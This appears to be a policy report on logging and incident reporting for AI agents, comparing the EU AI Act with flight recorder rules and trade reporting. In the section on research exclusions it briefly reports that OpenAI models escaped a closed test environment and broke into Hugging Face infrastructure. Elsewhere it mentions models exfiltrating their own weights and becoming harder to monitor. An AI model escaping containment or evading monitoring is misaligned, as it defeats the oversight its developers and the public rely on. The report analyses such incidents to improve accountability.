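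Many systems will also be exempt after 2027. The Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market before the starting date only if their design later changes significantly. Under the European Union's amending regulation, if a single unit was lawfully on the market by then, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

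How much the exemption matters for agents depends on what counts as a significant change. Developers often replace an agent's model, rewrite its standing instructions and add tools. If replacing the model counts, most agents will lose the exemption within months. If it doesn't, a company could sell a credit-scoring agent in November 2027 and keep updating it without ever having to produce a log under the Act. The regulation doesn't settle this, and companies have an incentive to describe their updates as minor.

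Two further changes concern AI in products. First, the Commission may limit how several articles apply, including Articles 12, 18, 19 and 21, where a product's own safety law gives equivalent or better protection. It must specify those cases by 2 August 2027. Second, machinery moves out of the Act's main regime. By August 2028, the Commission must add rules to machinery law that reflect Articles 12, 19 and 73, among others.

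### The missing standards

Providers would normally look to a technical standard to find out what to log. A provider that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the law once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. These standards are voluntary, so a provider can also show compliance in another way.

In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies for standards on the high-risk requirements, and in 2025 it replaced that request with M/613. On logging, M/613 refers back to Article 12, so it does not clarify which events are relevant under that article.

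The answer should come from the European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, but it is still a draft and gives no presumption of compliance. A parallel international project, ISO/IEC 24970, covers only AI system logging and aims to set common capabilities and a common information model for recording events. It became a draft international standard in 2025. Even when finished, it would give European companies the presumption of compliance only if the European bodies adopted it and the Commission published its reference.

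The Commission told member states in December 2025 that it was preparing guidelines to cover the gap and intended to publish them well before December 2027, according to the Council of the EU document. For now, a company designing its logs has only the text of Article 12 to work from, though the guidelines or the standard could still make the duty demanding.

### The thinnest log for a credit-scoring agent

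An invented example shows how little that might be. A bank uses an agent to assess loan applications from individuals, which makes the agent high-risk. The agent reads the application, requests a report from a credit bureau, extracts the applicant's income from bank statements, and produces a score and a recommendation. A loan officer makes the decision.

On 14 March 2028 an applicant uploads statements from two accounts. The tool that reads them fails on the second file. The scaffolding passes the error message to the model, which continues with only the first file and counts half of the applicant's income. The score is 512, below the bank's cut-off of 560, and the officer declines the loan.

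This may be the thinnest log that could satisfy Article 12:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14 March, 09:12:04 | Case 48213: assessment started, system version 3.2 |
| 14 March, 09:12:51 | Case 48213: assessment completed, score 512, no system error |
| 15 March, 02:00:00 | System updated from version 3.2 to version 3.3 |

The provider could defend each line. The update entry helps identify a substantial modification. The scores let the provider monitor how each version behaves, and the bank can see whether the agent is running and how often it fails. A regulator could object that the main risk in credit scoring is discrimination, which nobody can detect from a column of scores. The provider would reply that the bank can use the case number to match the scores with its own application files. It is hard to predict who would win, but the provider's argument would not be absurd.

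The applicant complains, and an investigator tries to answer the four questions.

*What happened?* The log shows that version 3.2 spent 47 seconds on the case and produced a score of 512. It doesn't show which documents the agent read or that one of them failed to open. The entry "no system error" is true because the software as a whole ran to the end, but it would mislead most readers.

The log does not record why this happened. A poor credit history, a mistake by the bureau, a misread statement or a biased model would all have left the same three lines.

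*Who or what authorised it?* The log contains no names. The bank's loan file presumably identifies the officer, but it may not show whether the officer checked the income or simply followed the recommendation.

*Could it happen again?* The version number helps somewhat, because the bank can look for other low scores from version 3.2. Rerunning the case is less likely to help, because the log contains neither the prompt nor the bureau's reply, and the provider has since updated the system. If the file tool had failed only briefly, a new run would read both statements and return a higher score. The investigator would then know that something was different in March, but not what it was.

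The bank also has trouble answering the applicant's request for an explanation. It could run the application again and explain the new result, but that explanation would describe a different assessment from the one that led to the refusal. Guda and colleagues ran into a similar problem with ordinary agent logs.

If the log also held the tool calls, their results and the assembled prompts, the investigator would find the error message for the second file, then a prompt with only one statement in it, then the score. That would make the failed tool the most likely cause, though fully establishing the cause would take more than a sequence of events. The provider could have kept all this with the scaffolding it already had.

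### Two readings of Article 12

A provider defending the thin log would argue that the Act's wording sets requirements for design, since the system must "allow for" recording and its capabilities must "enable" the recording of relevant events. The provider could add that the legislators listed particular fields when they wanted them, as they did for biometric identification, and that this list would have been mostly unnecessary if traceability already implied a full record.

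The purposive reading starts from Article 12's stated goal, a level of traceability of the system's functioning that is appropriate to its purpose. On this view, tracing how a system functioned requires being able to reconstruct what it did in a given case. Other parts of the Act seem to assume this. A ban on altering a system before others can evaluate the causes of an incident has little point if nobody can evaluate them. Post-market monitoring must include, where relevant, an analysis of the system's interaction with other AI systems, which a log of three lines per case could not support. EU courts regularly interpret legislation in light of its context and purpose, which gives this reading some legal basis. The biometric list can also be read as a minimum for one especially sensitive use, with no implications for other uses.

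The purposive reading seems the better interpretation for a system that decides whether people get credit or work, but it is much less useful to an engineer deciding what to log, because two providers could accept it in good faith and still log different things. "Appropriate" traceability might include tool calls and their results, and it might also include prompts or the exact version of another company's model. It is difficult to derive from the text a duty to keep the chain of thought or to keep an old version available for replay.

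Enforcement also favours the thin log, at least at first. For most of the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, the provider assesses its own compliance before putting the system on the market. No outside body has to review the log design until an authority decides to examine the system, which may be after an incident, when only the thin log is available.

### Agents outside the duty

Most of today's agents are not high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and general office work and software development are not among them. Article 12 therefore does not require logging for an agent that reads a company's email, books its travel or rewrites its code, even if the agent could delete a customer database. The amending regulation mentions "Agentic AI" only as a category in a list of codes for the bodies that certify AI systems.

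An office agent can become subject to the logging duty because of how people use it. If a company uses a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants, the company may become the provider of a high-risk system, because it has changed the agent's intended purpose. It would then be responsible for the logs and would need the original developer's help to produce them. Under the European Union's amending regulation, that help includes technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. But the developer owes none of it if it clearly specified, for example in its terms of use, that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, which could leave the company unable to fulfil its duty.

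A system listed in Annex III may still fall outside the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human assessment. The provider makes this judgement itself and documents it. The exception excludes systems that profile people, so the credit-scoring agent could not use it.

The Act does not cover systems built solely for scientific research, or research and testing done before a system goes on the market or into service. The second exclusion covers evaluations in a laboratory's closed test environment but not tests under real-world conditions. The Act has no clear rule for cases where a system gets out of a closed test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped such an environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Article 12 would not have required a log of that test even if the article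 had already applied.

### Incident reports on general-purpose models

OpenAI disclosed the July incident to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that it was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents of this kind may not be. The reporting duty comes from Article 55, which has applied since August 2025. It requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, whether or not anyone uses the model in a high-risk system.

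In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that shows providers how to comply, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Unlike Article 12, the code lists what should be included. A report should give the dates of the incident, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, and the model involved. It should analyze the root cause, covering the model's outputs, the inputs that contributed to them and any safeguards that failed. Signatories should also report related patterns from their monitoring, such as data on near misses.

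The deadlines for a first report range from two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for most other harms. Signatories must report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights or a model copying its own weights out, within five days. They must keep the documentation for at least five years.

This is much closer to what Ezell and colleagues ask for, but it is a list of contents for a report written after the event. The code does not require signatories to have kept an activity log of the run, and they promise the information only to the best of their knowledge. When another company's agent fails, the model's provider may have the prompts and outputs but will not usually know what the agent's tools did. If the provider has agreed not to store the customer's data, it may not have the prompts and outputs either.

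The AI Office can ask for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission requested further information from OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent incidents. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission's need to ask for the number of incidents suggests that the reports it already had did not give a full count.

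### China and Singapore

Since 2017, China's Cybersecurity Law has required network operators, including companies that offer agents online, to keep network logs for at least six months. Under rules on labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, a service may supply content without a visible label if a user asks for it, but must then keep logs for six months that include who received it. Such records could help the authorities find a person, but they would not show why an agent took a particular step.

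Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published voluntary guidance for agents, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to decide what their monitoring is for before they choose what to log, and to prioritise high-risk actions such as changing database records or making payments. It also recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to a responsible person or department. A bank that followed this advice could tell an investigator which agent had acted and who was responsible for it, information that was missing from the three-line log.

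## Flight recorders: the rules and what accident investigations got from them

The AI Act leaves most providers to decide which events to record, whereas US aviation law lists 91 measurements for airlines to record and specifies how often to take each one. The list grew largely because investigators kept finding accidents they could not explain from the recorded data.

### What the rules require

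A large airliner carries a flight data recorder, which stores measurements such as altitude and engine power, and a cockpit voice recorder, which stores the pilots' speech and background sounds such as alarms and switch clicks. The voice recording gives some evidence of what the pilots noticed and intended, though pilots do not say everything they think. A model's chain of thought, which may be the AI counterpart of the voice recording, also leaves out some of the model's reasoning.

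The international requirements are in Annex 6 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains the annex, and each country writes it into its own law. The US version is in the official online regulations, under eCFR's *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes*. Recorders must run continuously from the start of the take-off roll to the end of the landing roll. Many of the 91 listed measurements are required only "when an information source is installed", so an airline must record them if the aircraft already has the sensors but need not add any.

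A separate table, *Appendix M to Part 121* of the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), sets the range, accuracy and sampling interval of the measurements. Quantities that change quickly need more frequent samples.

| Measurement | Interval between samples |
|---|---|
| Vertical acceleration | 1/8 second |
| Rudder pedals; rudder surface | 1/2 second |
| Autopilot on or off | 1 second |
| Landing gear position | 4 seconds |
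| Selected decision height (where the crew must see the runway or climb away) | 64 seconds |

The times of all recorded data must agree to within one second. The airline must also keep the documents an investigator needs to convert the stored numbers into feet, degrees or pounds of force.

Manufacturers test whether the recorder's memory unit can survive a crash. Under the usual industry standard, it must withstand a shock of 3,400 times the force of gravity, an hour in a fire at 1,100°C and a month at the water pressure 6,000 metres down. The unit also has a beacon to help divers find it.

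The rule requires the airline to keep at least the last 25 hours of flight data, while the AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. But when a serious accident ends a flight, the airline must remove the recorder from the aircraft and keep its data for at least 60 days, or longer if the authorities ask. Because the airline must preserve them after an accident, those 25 hours of data may be more useful to an investigator than six months of AI logs that a company can delete on schedule.

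### How the rudder got onto the list

On 3 March 1991, a United Airlines Boeing 737 approaching Colorado Springs rolled to the right and dived into the ground, killing all 25 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, could not determine why. On 8 September 1994, a USAir 737 approaching Pittsburgh rolled to the left and dived, killing 132.

Investigators suspected the rudder, the hinged panel on the tail that swings the nose left or right. A pilot might have pushed a pedal, or the mechanism might have moved the rudder without a command. Investigators could not tell which from the flight recorders, because neither recorded the position of the rudder or the pedals. The United aircraft recorded altitude, airspeed, heading, vertical acceleration and the moments when the pilots used the radio. The USAir aircraft recorded eleven measurements,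 including roll and engine thrust.

NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1995), a letter to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains why the list covered how the aircraft moved but included little about the controls that moved it. Earlier investigations had mostly concerned wind shear, aircraft that ran off the runway during take-off, and aircraft that crews flew into the ground while still in control. Limited storage had also kept the list short.

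The letter compares the 737 investigations with two accidents in which the recorders held far more data. In October 1994, an ATR 72 whose recorder tracked 98 measurements crashed at Roselawn, Indiana. Within hours of receiving the recorder, investigators knew that the autopilot had disengaged and that the ailerons, the wing panels that roll an aircraft, had swung almost fully to one side within a quarter of a second. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations within days, before it had determined the cause.

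In the other accident, both engines of a Saab 340B failed in flight. The 128 recorded measurements included the position of the power levers. Just as the propellers began to overspeed, the levers had moved into a range that the flight manual prohibits in the air. A few extra sensors were enough for the NTSB to rule out the propeller faults that had affected a similar aircraft. Ruling out a cause is hard when the record is incomplete (see Section 1).

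The NTSB also wanted recorders to store both the pilot's control inputs and the movements of the corresponding control surfaces. The rules had allowed most aircraft to record only one of the two if investigators could calculate the other from it. But in some failures on the 737, a surface could move without any movement of the control. Similarly, an AI agent's log has one entry for the tool call the model requested and another for the action the tool carried out. An investigator who has only the first entry has to assume that the tool worked.

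The NTSB estimated that upgrading an older aircraft would cost at most $70,000. It assumed the aircraft would have 150 seats, 65% of them full, and make three flights a day for ten years. At that rate it would carry about 1.07 million passengers, and the upgrade would cost less than seven cents per passenger. The NTSB asked the FAA to have every airline 737 upgraded by the end of 1995.

The FAA agreed about the measurements but not about the date, which it said would have grounded many aircraft. It set up a working group with airlines, manufacturers and pilots, proposed a rule in July 1996 and issued the final version a year later. The FAA's *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Rules* (1997) includes the industry's objections. The manufacturer AVRO complained that the list seemed to have been drawn up for one type of aircraft with a few accidents. The FAA replied that all aircraft have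 the functions on the list. Embraer, also a manufacturer, wanted to keep calculating control movements instead of recording them. The FAA answered that such calculations can involve too many variables to support a finding of probable cause. It conceded that the upgrades were expensive and that the safety benefit might not be visible at first.

The rule asks more of newer aircraft:

| Built | Measurements required |
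|---|---|
| By 11 October 1991 | 18 or 22, depending on the existing equipment |
| After 11 October 1991 | 34 |
| After 18 August 2000 | 57 |
| After 19 August 2002 | 88 |

Aircraft already in service had until August 2001 to comply. The first 18 items include rudder position and rudder pedal input, so even old aircraft had to record them, except for a few types that the FAA exempted.

The NTSB had to explain the USAir crash without those measurements. According to its March 1999 announcement of its findings, this took two public hearings and a very long series of tests, including simulations, flights through another aircraft's wake and examinations of parts from dozens of aircraft. Investigators could infer the rudder's movement from the aircraft's recorded motion, because an aircraft responds to its rudder in a known way. The voice recorder also helped. In findings reproduced by the FAA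 (2022), the NTSB judged that the evidence on human performance did not support the idea that the crew held full left rudder for more than 20 seconds until impact.

The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* concludes that the rudder "most likely" moved opposite to the pilots' command after a valve jammed. The parties agreed that the rudder had moved but disagreed about why. AVweb's *USAir 427* reports that US Airways wrote that everyone seemed to accept that the rudder had gone fully left, and summarises Boeing's position that the recorder data were "inadequate to prove definitive events". Two years after its report, the NTSB attributed the Colorado Springs crash to the same kind of malfunction, again using the words "most likely".

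The NTSB had also asked for more 737 data, such as the force on the pedals and the commands to the yaw damper, which makes small automatic rudder corrections. It wanted this by July 2000, according to the FAA's record of the 1999 recommendations. The eventual rule covers only 737s built after August 2000 and gave airlines until February 2011 to comply.

It took ten years from the first crash to get rudder data from the existing fleet, and almost twenty to get everything the NTSB wanted from newer 737s. Learning from accidents what to record was slow, and it depended on investigators who could say exactly which measurement they had lacked. AI developers change their systems much faster than airlines replace aircraft, so a list of what to log based on past incidents could be out of date sooner.

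### The 737 MAX

By 2018, recorders held far more data, and investigators faced different limits. On 29 October that year, a new Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. Its recorder held about 1,800 measurements from 19 flights. They showed that the two sensors measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air disagreed by about 20 degrees, and that an automatic system repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots pulled it back up more than twenty times. The data also covered the previous flight, when the same fault appeared and a different crew switched off the electric trim and landed safely.

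That answered most questions about what happened, but not why Boeing had built the system, called MCAS, to act on a single sensor, or why the pilots' manuals didn't describe it. Indonesia's final report in 2019 used design and certification documents to criticise Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond. It also traced the faulty sensor to a Florida repair shop that had miscalibrated it. In 2020, a US House committee published internal Boeing records from 2012. According to these records, a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS activation in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic.

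Ezell and colleagues call these system factors, and no flight recorder could have captured them. People investigating an incident involving an AI agent would need the equivalent documents from its developer. The technical documentation that the AI Act requires providers to keep might not include internal messages like Boeing's.

A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people. Its recorder again showed a false sensor reading followed by MCAS commands, but investigators with the same flight data disagreed about what had gone wrong with the sensor. Ethiopia's final report in 2022 blamed an electrical fault that originated in manufacturing. The NTSB thought something, probably a bird, had struck the sensor.

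### Recordings that miss the event

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX soon after it left Portland, Oregon. The crew landed safely. The voice recorder was undamaged, but it could hold only two hours of audio. It kept running on the ground, and nobody cut its power in time, so it overwrote its recording of the whole flight. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the same thing had happened in ten of the agency's investigations since 2018.

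Investigators lost evidence about how the crew had communicated and which alarms had sounded, but they could still determine that the panel had come off because four bolts were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel for a repair and closed it without the bolts, and a photograph from a text message between workers showed it in place without them. The lack of a factory record of this work hurt the investigation more than the loss of evidence from the aircraft. Without that record, and with Boeing's security video also overwritten, the NTSB could not establish who had closed the panel.

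The NTSB had been calling for longer voice recordings since 2018, and the accident strengthened its case. ICAO already required 25-hour recordings on airliners over 27 tonnes built from 2022. Congress ordered the same for the United States in 2024. The FAA published *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* on 2 February 2026. According to an FAA notice, the requirement covers airliners built on or after 16 May 2025. AVweb's *FAA Sets 25-hour Cockpit Voice Recorder Standard for New Aircraft* reports deadlines in 2027 and 2029 for smaller aircraft, and an extra cost of at most about $5,209 per aircraft.

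The FAA's rule does not cover the existing fleet, but PolicyRisk's summary of the rule (2026) notes that the 2024 law gives airlines six years to replace the old recorders on those aircraft. Until 2030, many older US airliners may still carry recorders that erase the cockpit audio of an emergency two hours later.

Both recorders on Jeju Air flight 2216 stopped about four minutes before the aircraft crashed in South Korea on 29 December 2024, so a longer recording capacity would not have helped. The Boeing 737 flew into a flock of birds, landed on its belly and hit a concrete structure beyond the runway, killing 179 of the 181 people on board. The recorders depended on the aircraft's electrical supply, which can fail when a bird strike damages both engines. US rules require about ten minutes of backup power for the voice recorder on aircraft built since April 2010, but this aircraft was built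 in 2009.

The four missing minutes would have covered the crew's most important decisions. South Korean investigators had to rely on the engines, the cockpit switches in the wreckage, airport video and the recordings from before the gap. In July 2025 they were reported to have evidence that the pilots had shut down the less damaged engine, but they cancelled a public briefing after the victims' families objected that the conclusion was premature.

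Agents could have a similar weakness, since a log written by the scaffolding stops if the scaffolding crashes. It would be better for another system to keep the record.

### Air India 171

On 12 June 2025, an Air India Boeing 787 lost power seconds after taking off from Ahmedabad and crashed into a medical college, killing 260 people. A 787 carries two recorders, each storing both flight data and audio. Aviation Today reports that the rear recorder was too damaged to read, but the front one yielded about 49 hours of flight data and two hours of audio.

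Searchers found the engine power levers near idle, but the flight recorder showed that they had been at take-off power until impact. It also showed that both engine fuel switches had moved from RUN to CUTOFF, one after the other (News On AIR, *AAIB preliminary report reveals fuel cutoff switches transitioned from RUN to CUTOFF*, 2025). The switches returned to RUN about ten seconds later, too late for the engines to recover.

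It was partly luck that US rules would have required the fuel cut-off position to be recorded. Appendix M lists it only among "additional engine parameters", which are to be recorded where capacity permits, and ranks it fifth of six, behind engine vibration and fuel flow. Modern aircraft like the 787 record much more than the rules require.

The recorder does not show what moved the switches. According to Fortune (2025), one pilot asks the other on the voice recording why he cut off the fuel, and the other replies that he did not. The preliminary report did not identify the speakers. It mentioned a 2018 FAA bulletin about locks on such switches that could disengage. Air India had not carried out the optional inspections the bulletin suggested.

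Investigators have since ruled out one version of the mechanical explanation. In July 2026 the Indian government told Parliament that tests had found nothing abnormal in the locking mechanism, according to IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026). The larger unit containing the switches was still being examined at the manufacturer. The Kathmandu Post's *Air india crash probe enters final stages after cockpit recorder, psychology reviews* (2026) reports that India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) said in a court filing that month that it had prepared a voice transcript and conducted a "psychological autopsy", without naming its subject. The AAIB was still waiting for an analysis of data from an engine monitoring unit.

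The captain's father and a pilots' federation reject the suggestion of a deliberate act. They have given India's Supreme Court material that they say points to an electrical failure, according to The Wire's *Supreme Court Defers AI-171 Crash Probe Appeal* (2026). AirlineRatings' *The Air India 171 crash one year on* (2026) claims that the emergency turbine, a small propeller that drops out to supply power, deployed about 2.5 seconds before the fuel switches moved. No official report has confirmed this. If it is true, the aircraft was in electrical trouble before the fuel was cut. The flight data may settle the order, since 2.5 seconds is more than the one-second timing tolerance in the US rule, but only if the recorder captured both events.

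Business Standard's *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt* (2026) reports that the government told the court on 18 November 2026 that the investigation was in its final stage. After seventeen months of work with a detailed and mostly intact record, investigators had given a clear account of what happened but had not published a finding about why.

### Who holds the data, and for what purpose

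An airline owns its recorders, but after a serious accident a government investigator takes control of them. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built can each send a representative, with advisers from companies such as Boeing. The manufacturer contributes expertise but does not run the investigation, whereas under the AI Act the provider investigates its own system first.

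Under Annex 13, an investigation's only purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Courts and prosecutors may pursue blame and liability in separate proceedings. Pilots and engineers are expected to speak more openly if their words are unlikely to be used against them, so Annex 13 restricts the use of voice recordings, witness statements and medical records outside the investigation, unless a competent authority decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the likely harm to future investigations. The final report may quote a recording where it is relevant to the analysis. US law goes further in one respect by barring the NTSB's conclusions as evidence in a claim for damages.

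The AAIB relied on these protections in its July 2026 filing. The Pioneer's *Draft final probe report in Ahmedabad plane crash to be ready* (2026) quotes its claim of an "absolute statutory prohibition" on giving cockpit recordings to the public or to an outside committee. Victims' families responded by demanding the flight data and voice transcript, according to Business Standard's *AI-171 victims' kin seek black box data, memorial after AAIB affidavit* (2026).

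Secrecy is harder to defend once an agency has released part of the evidence. The AAIB's preliminary report paraphrased one exchange between the pilots, and the press then speculated about the captain. In September 2025, India's Supreme Court called the "piecemeal and selective" release irresponsible but refused to order disclosure of the full record, according to Asianet Newsable. The crew's families suffered the harm the protections are meant to prevent, and outsiders still lacked the evidence to judge whether the suspicion was fair.

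Confidential reporting of AI incidents could face the same problem, because confidentiality works only if people trust the investigator. In the Air India case, some petitioners objected to conflicts of interest on the investigating team.

### Cameras in the cockpit

A camera would probably have shown whether a hand moved the Air India switches. The NTSB has recommended cockpit image recorders since 2000, after several crashes in which flight data and sound recordings left the crew's actions uncertain. Images can also show smoke, a pilot's failure to react, or what the instruments displayed. Willie Walsh, a former pilot and head of the airline trade association IATA, said in July 2025 that the Air India crash was a strong argument for cameras.

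Pilots' unions have resisted for as long as the NTSB has asked. Their objections differ in strength:

- Cameras would intrude on the privacy of people at work, and footage of a crew's last moments could leak. Broadcasters have already aired cockpit sound from several accidents.
- Airlines or prosecutors could use the footage to discipline or charge crews. This is a serious concern in countries where police routinely investigate accidents and the protections in Annex 13 are weak in practice.
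- Images invite overconfidence. A hand near a switch does not prove that it moved the switch, and a viewer who already suspects a pilot may see what they expect.
- The money would do more good if airlines spent it on more and better flight data. The Air Line Pilots Association, the largest pilots' union in North America, has argued this for years.

The NTSB replies that US law already protects cockpit images as it does sound, and that the equipment could store images in the same crash-resistant memory and overwrite them as routinely. ICAO's guidance suggests aiming the camera to leave out the heads and shoulders of seated pilots. The AAIB's filing shows that India's rules also treat image recordings as confidential.

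The last union argument was persuasive for the 737 rudder, where extra sensors would have answered the question, but it is less so for Air India 171, whose recorder captured the switches. More measurements of the aircraft cannot show what a person did unless a sensor can distinguish a deliberate movement from one with another cause.

The FAA has never required cockpit cameras on airliners. ICAO requires large aircraft of new designs, those submitted for approval from 2023, to record what the cockpit screens display and how the crew operates switches and controls. The recordings need not show the crew. Because aircraft designs stay in use for decades, few aircraft covered by this rule will be flying soon.

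### Records of ordinary flights

Most flight data come from flights on which nothing went wrong. Many airliners copy their measurements to a quick access recorder, which is easy to download but not built to survive a crash. Annex 6 requires airlines that fly aircraft over 27 tonnes to analyse such data routinely. In the United States, airlines do so under a voluntary programme that the FAA supervises.

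Software checks the data from every flight and flags events such as a steep descent near the ground or a late touchdown. Analysts check that the event is real and look for others like it. At many airlines, only a designated "gatekeeper", often a pilot the union trusts, can identify the crew and ask them what happened. Annex 6 requires these programmes to be non-punitive and to protect the people whose data they use. The FAA also runs a system that pools anonymised data from many airlines, so researchers can look for problems too rare for one airline to notice.

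This provides the base rates that safety researchers need. For instance, an airline can learn that unstable approaches are unusually frequent at one airport, which accident reports alone would not reveal, and investigate the procedure there before a crash happens.

Routine data can also help explain a single accident. After the ATR 72 crash in 1994, the NTSB examined recordings from seven other ATRs that had reportedly had control problems, and three showed important similarities to the accident flight. Recordings helped less with the twelve 737 incidents the NTSB investigated between the Colorado Springs crash and its 1995 letter, in which the rudder behaved oddly or the aircraft rolled without a command. All the crews survived, but the recorders held only the basic five measurements, so investigators had little beyond the pilots' memories.

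Monitoring software that looks for known warning signs will miss problems nobody thought to define, although researchers have developed methods that search for unusual flights without a fixed list. A late touchdown also looks much the same in the data whether the pilot was tired, distracted or avoiding a bird. Airlines find out why it happened by asking the crew, who have some reason to answer honestly as long as the programme does not punish them.

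## Trade reporting: the rules and what market investigations got from them

Trade reporting is better evidence than aviation on whether investigators can match records from different organisations. An aircraft carries its own recorders, so most of the data about a flight is in one place. A securities order can pass through several brokers and exchanges within a second, and each holds only part of its history. AI agents often also depend on several companies, with one company's scaffolding calling another's model and a third's tools.

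Market investigators use three kinds of record. Transaction reports describe completed trades. Order records also cover orders that a trader changed or cancelled. Communications records hold calls, emails and chat messages, which are often the best evidence of what a trader intended.

### The European rules

Article 26 of the EU's Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation (MiFIR) requires investment firms to report their trades to a national regulator by the end of the next working day. According to the text on the website of ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, a report must include the instrument, quantity, price and time. It must also identify the client, and the people and algorithms within the firm responsible for deciding on the trade and carrying it out. A technical standard called RTS 22 sets out the report as a form with 65 fields.

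Two of those fields concern automated decisions. Field 57 identifies the person or algorithm that decided to buy or sell. The UK kept this provision after leaving the EU, and it appears in *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's markets regulator. Field 59 identifies the person or algorithm that decided how to carry out the trade, for example which exchange to use, according to the text at Better Regulation, a legal database. The firm must give each algorithm an identifying code that applies to only one set of program code or one trading strategy, and must never reuse that code.

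With these codes, a regulator that suspects an algorithm can look up that algorithm's trades on every market. But field 57 applies only to decisions that a firm makes for itself or under a mandate to invest a client's money at its discretion. If a client's own algorithm makes the decision, the broker's report identifies the client but not the algorithm.

Investigators would learn less from an identifier for an AI agent, because an agent's behaviour depends heavily on what it reads. In Guda and colleagues' deployment, an outdated policy in the document store caused the agents to require extra checks for customers who no longer needed them. The agents' program code need not have changed when the policy did, so its identifier could have stayed the same.

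Article 25 of MiFIR requires investment firms to keep data on all their orders and trades for five years, and trading venues to do the same for the orders in their systems. Another standard, RTS 24, sets out what a venue's order records must contain, including the codes that identify the algorithms. This data stays with the firm or venue until a regulator requests it. Firms that use trading algorithms must also record who made each material change to the software, who approved it, when it was made and what it changed. This record is close to the change log that Ezell and colleagues want from AI developers.

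Under a related directive, firms must record calls and electronic messages about trades, even if the trades never happen, and keep them for five years, or seven if the regulator asks. Financial firms will keep their AI Act logs among records like these, but the trading rules do not require them to log an agent's prompts or tool calls.

A third standard, RTS 25, covers clocks. As adopted in 2016, it set these limits for firms on how far a clock could differ from Coordinated Universal Time:

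| Activity | Largest permitted difference |
|---|---|
| High-frequency algorithmic trading | 100 microseconds |
| Most other electronic trading | 1 millisecond |
| Trading by voice | 1 second |

US rules are looser and allow brokers' clocks to be off by up to 50 milliseconds for most electronic events. If two brokers' clocks are wrong in opposite directions, their timestamps could differ by up to 100 milliseconds, which is long enough for an algorithm to send and cancel many orders. A US rule proposed in November 2026 would leave the limit at 50 milliseconds and require firms to check their clocks before the market opens, recheck them during the day and keep logs of the checks for three years, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

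### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has a single database of orders, the Consolidated Audit Trail. It covers US-listed shares and options, and shares that trade outside exchanges. Brokers and exchanges must report each order's arrival and every later transfer to another firm, change, cancellation and trade. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), which sought public comments on the system, gives the volume as 154 trillion events in 2024. The 2016 plan's estimate was about 14.6 trillion records a year.

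Before the audit trail, regulators relied mainly on "blue sheets", forms (later an electronic system) on which brokers answer requests about particular trades. Blue sheets include the customer's name and address but cover only completed trades. A regulator looking for spoofing, which means placing orders to move the price without intending to trade, also needs to see the trader's cancelled orders.

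The audit trail links an order's steps in what the plan calls a "daisy chain". Each firm gives the order its own identifier. When one firm passes it to another, both report the transfer, and the database matches the two reports. It then gives the whole chain one identifier. Matching takes time because some reports contain errors:

| Deadline (8 a.m. Eastern time unless stated) | Step |
|---|---|
| Day after the trade | Firms report their events |
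| Same day, noon | The database's operator sends back errors |
| Second day | Regulators can see the raw data |
| Third day | Firms resubmit corrected data |
| Sixth day | Regulators can see corrected, linked data |

Some trades also cannot be traced back to a customer's order, a problem familiar to anyone who has tried to match an agent's logs. A broker may combine several customers' orders into one larger order. Some brokers hold customer orders in one system and trade through another, with no direct link between the two, so they cannot report which customer order led to which trade. The SEC has excused them from linking the systems until January 2028. Until then, an investigator may have accurate records from both systems and still be unable to connect them.

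### One order through the records

Suppose a pension fund asks Broker A to sell 40,000 shares. Broker A's algorithm splits the order into smaller ones and sends the first to Broker B, which passes it to an exchange.

| Time | Event | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.000 | The fund's order arrives | Broker A |
| 10:00:02.100 | A sends 5,000 shares to B | A and B |
| 10:00:02.130 | B sends them to the exchange | B and the exchange |
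| 10:00:02.135 | 3,000 shares sell | The exchange |
| 10:00:02.900 | A cancels the other 2,000 | A, B and the exchange |
| 10:11:30.000 | A sends the next 5,000 to B | A and B |

A regulator can follow the first 5,000 shares from the fund to the exchange and back. The link between reports is more useful here than the clocks. If B's clock ran slightly slow, B would appear to have received the order before A sent it. But both reports carry the same identifier, so the regulator would still know which event came first.

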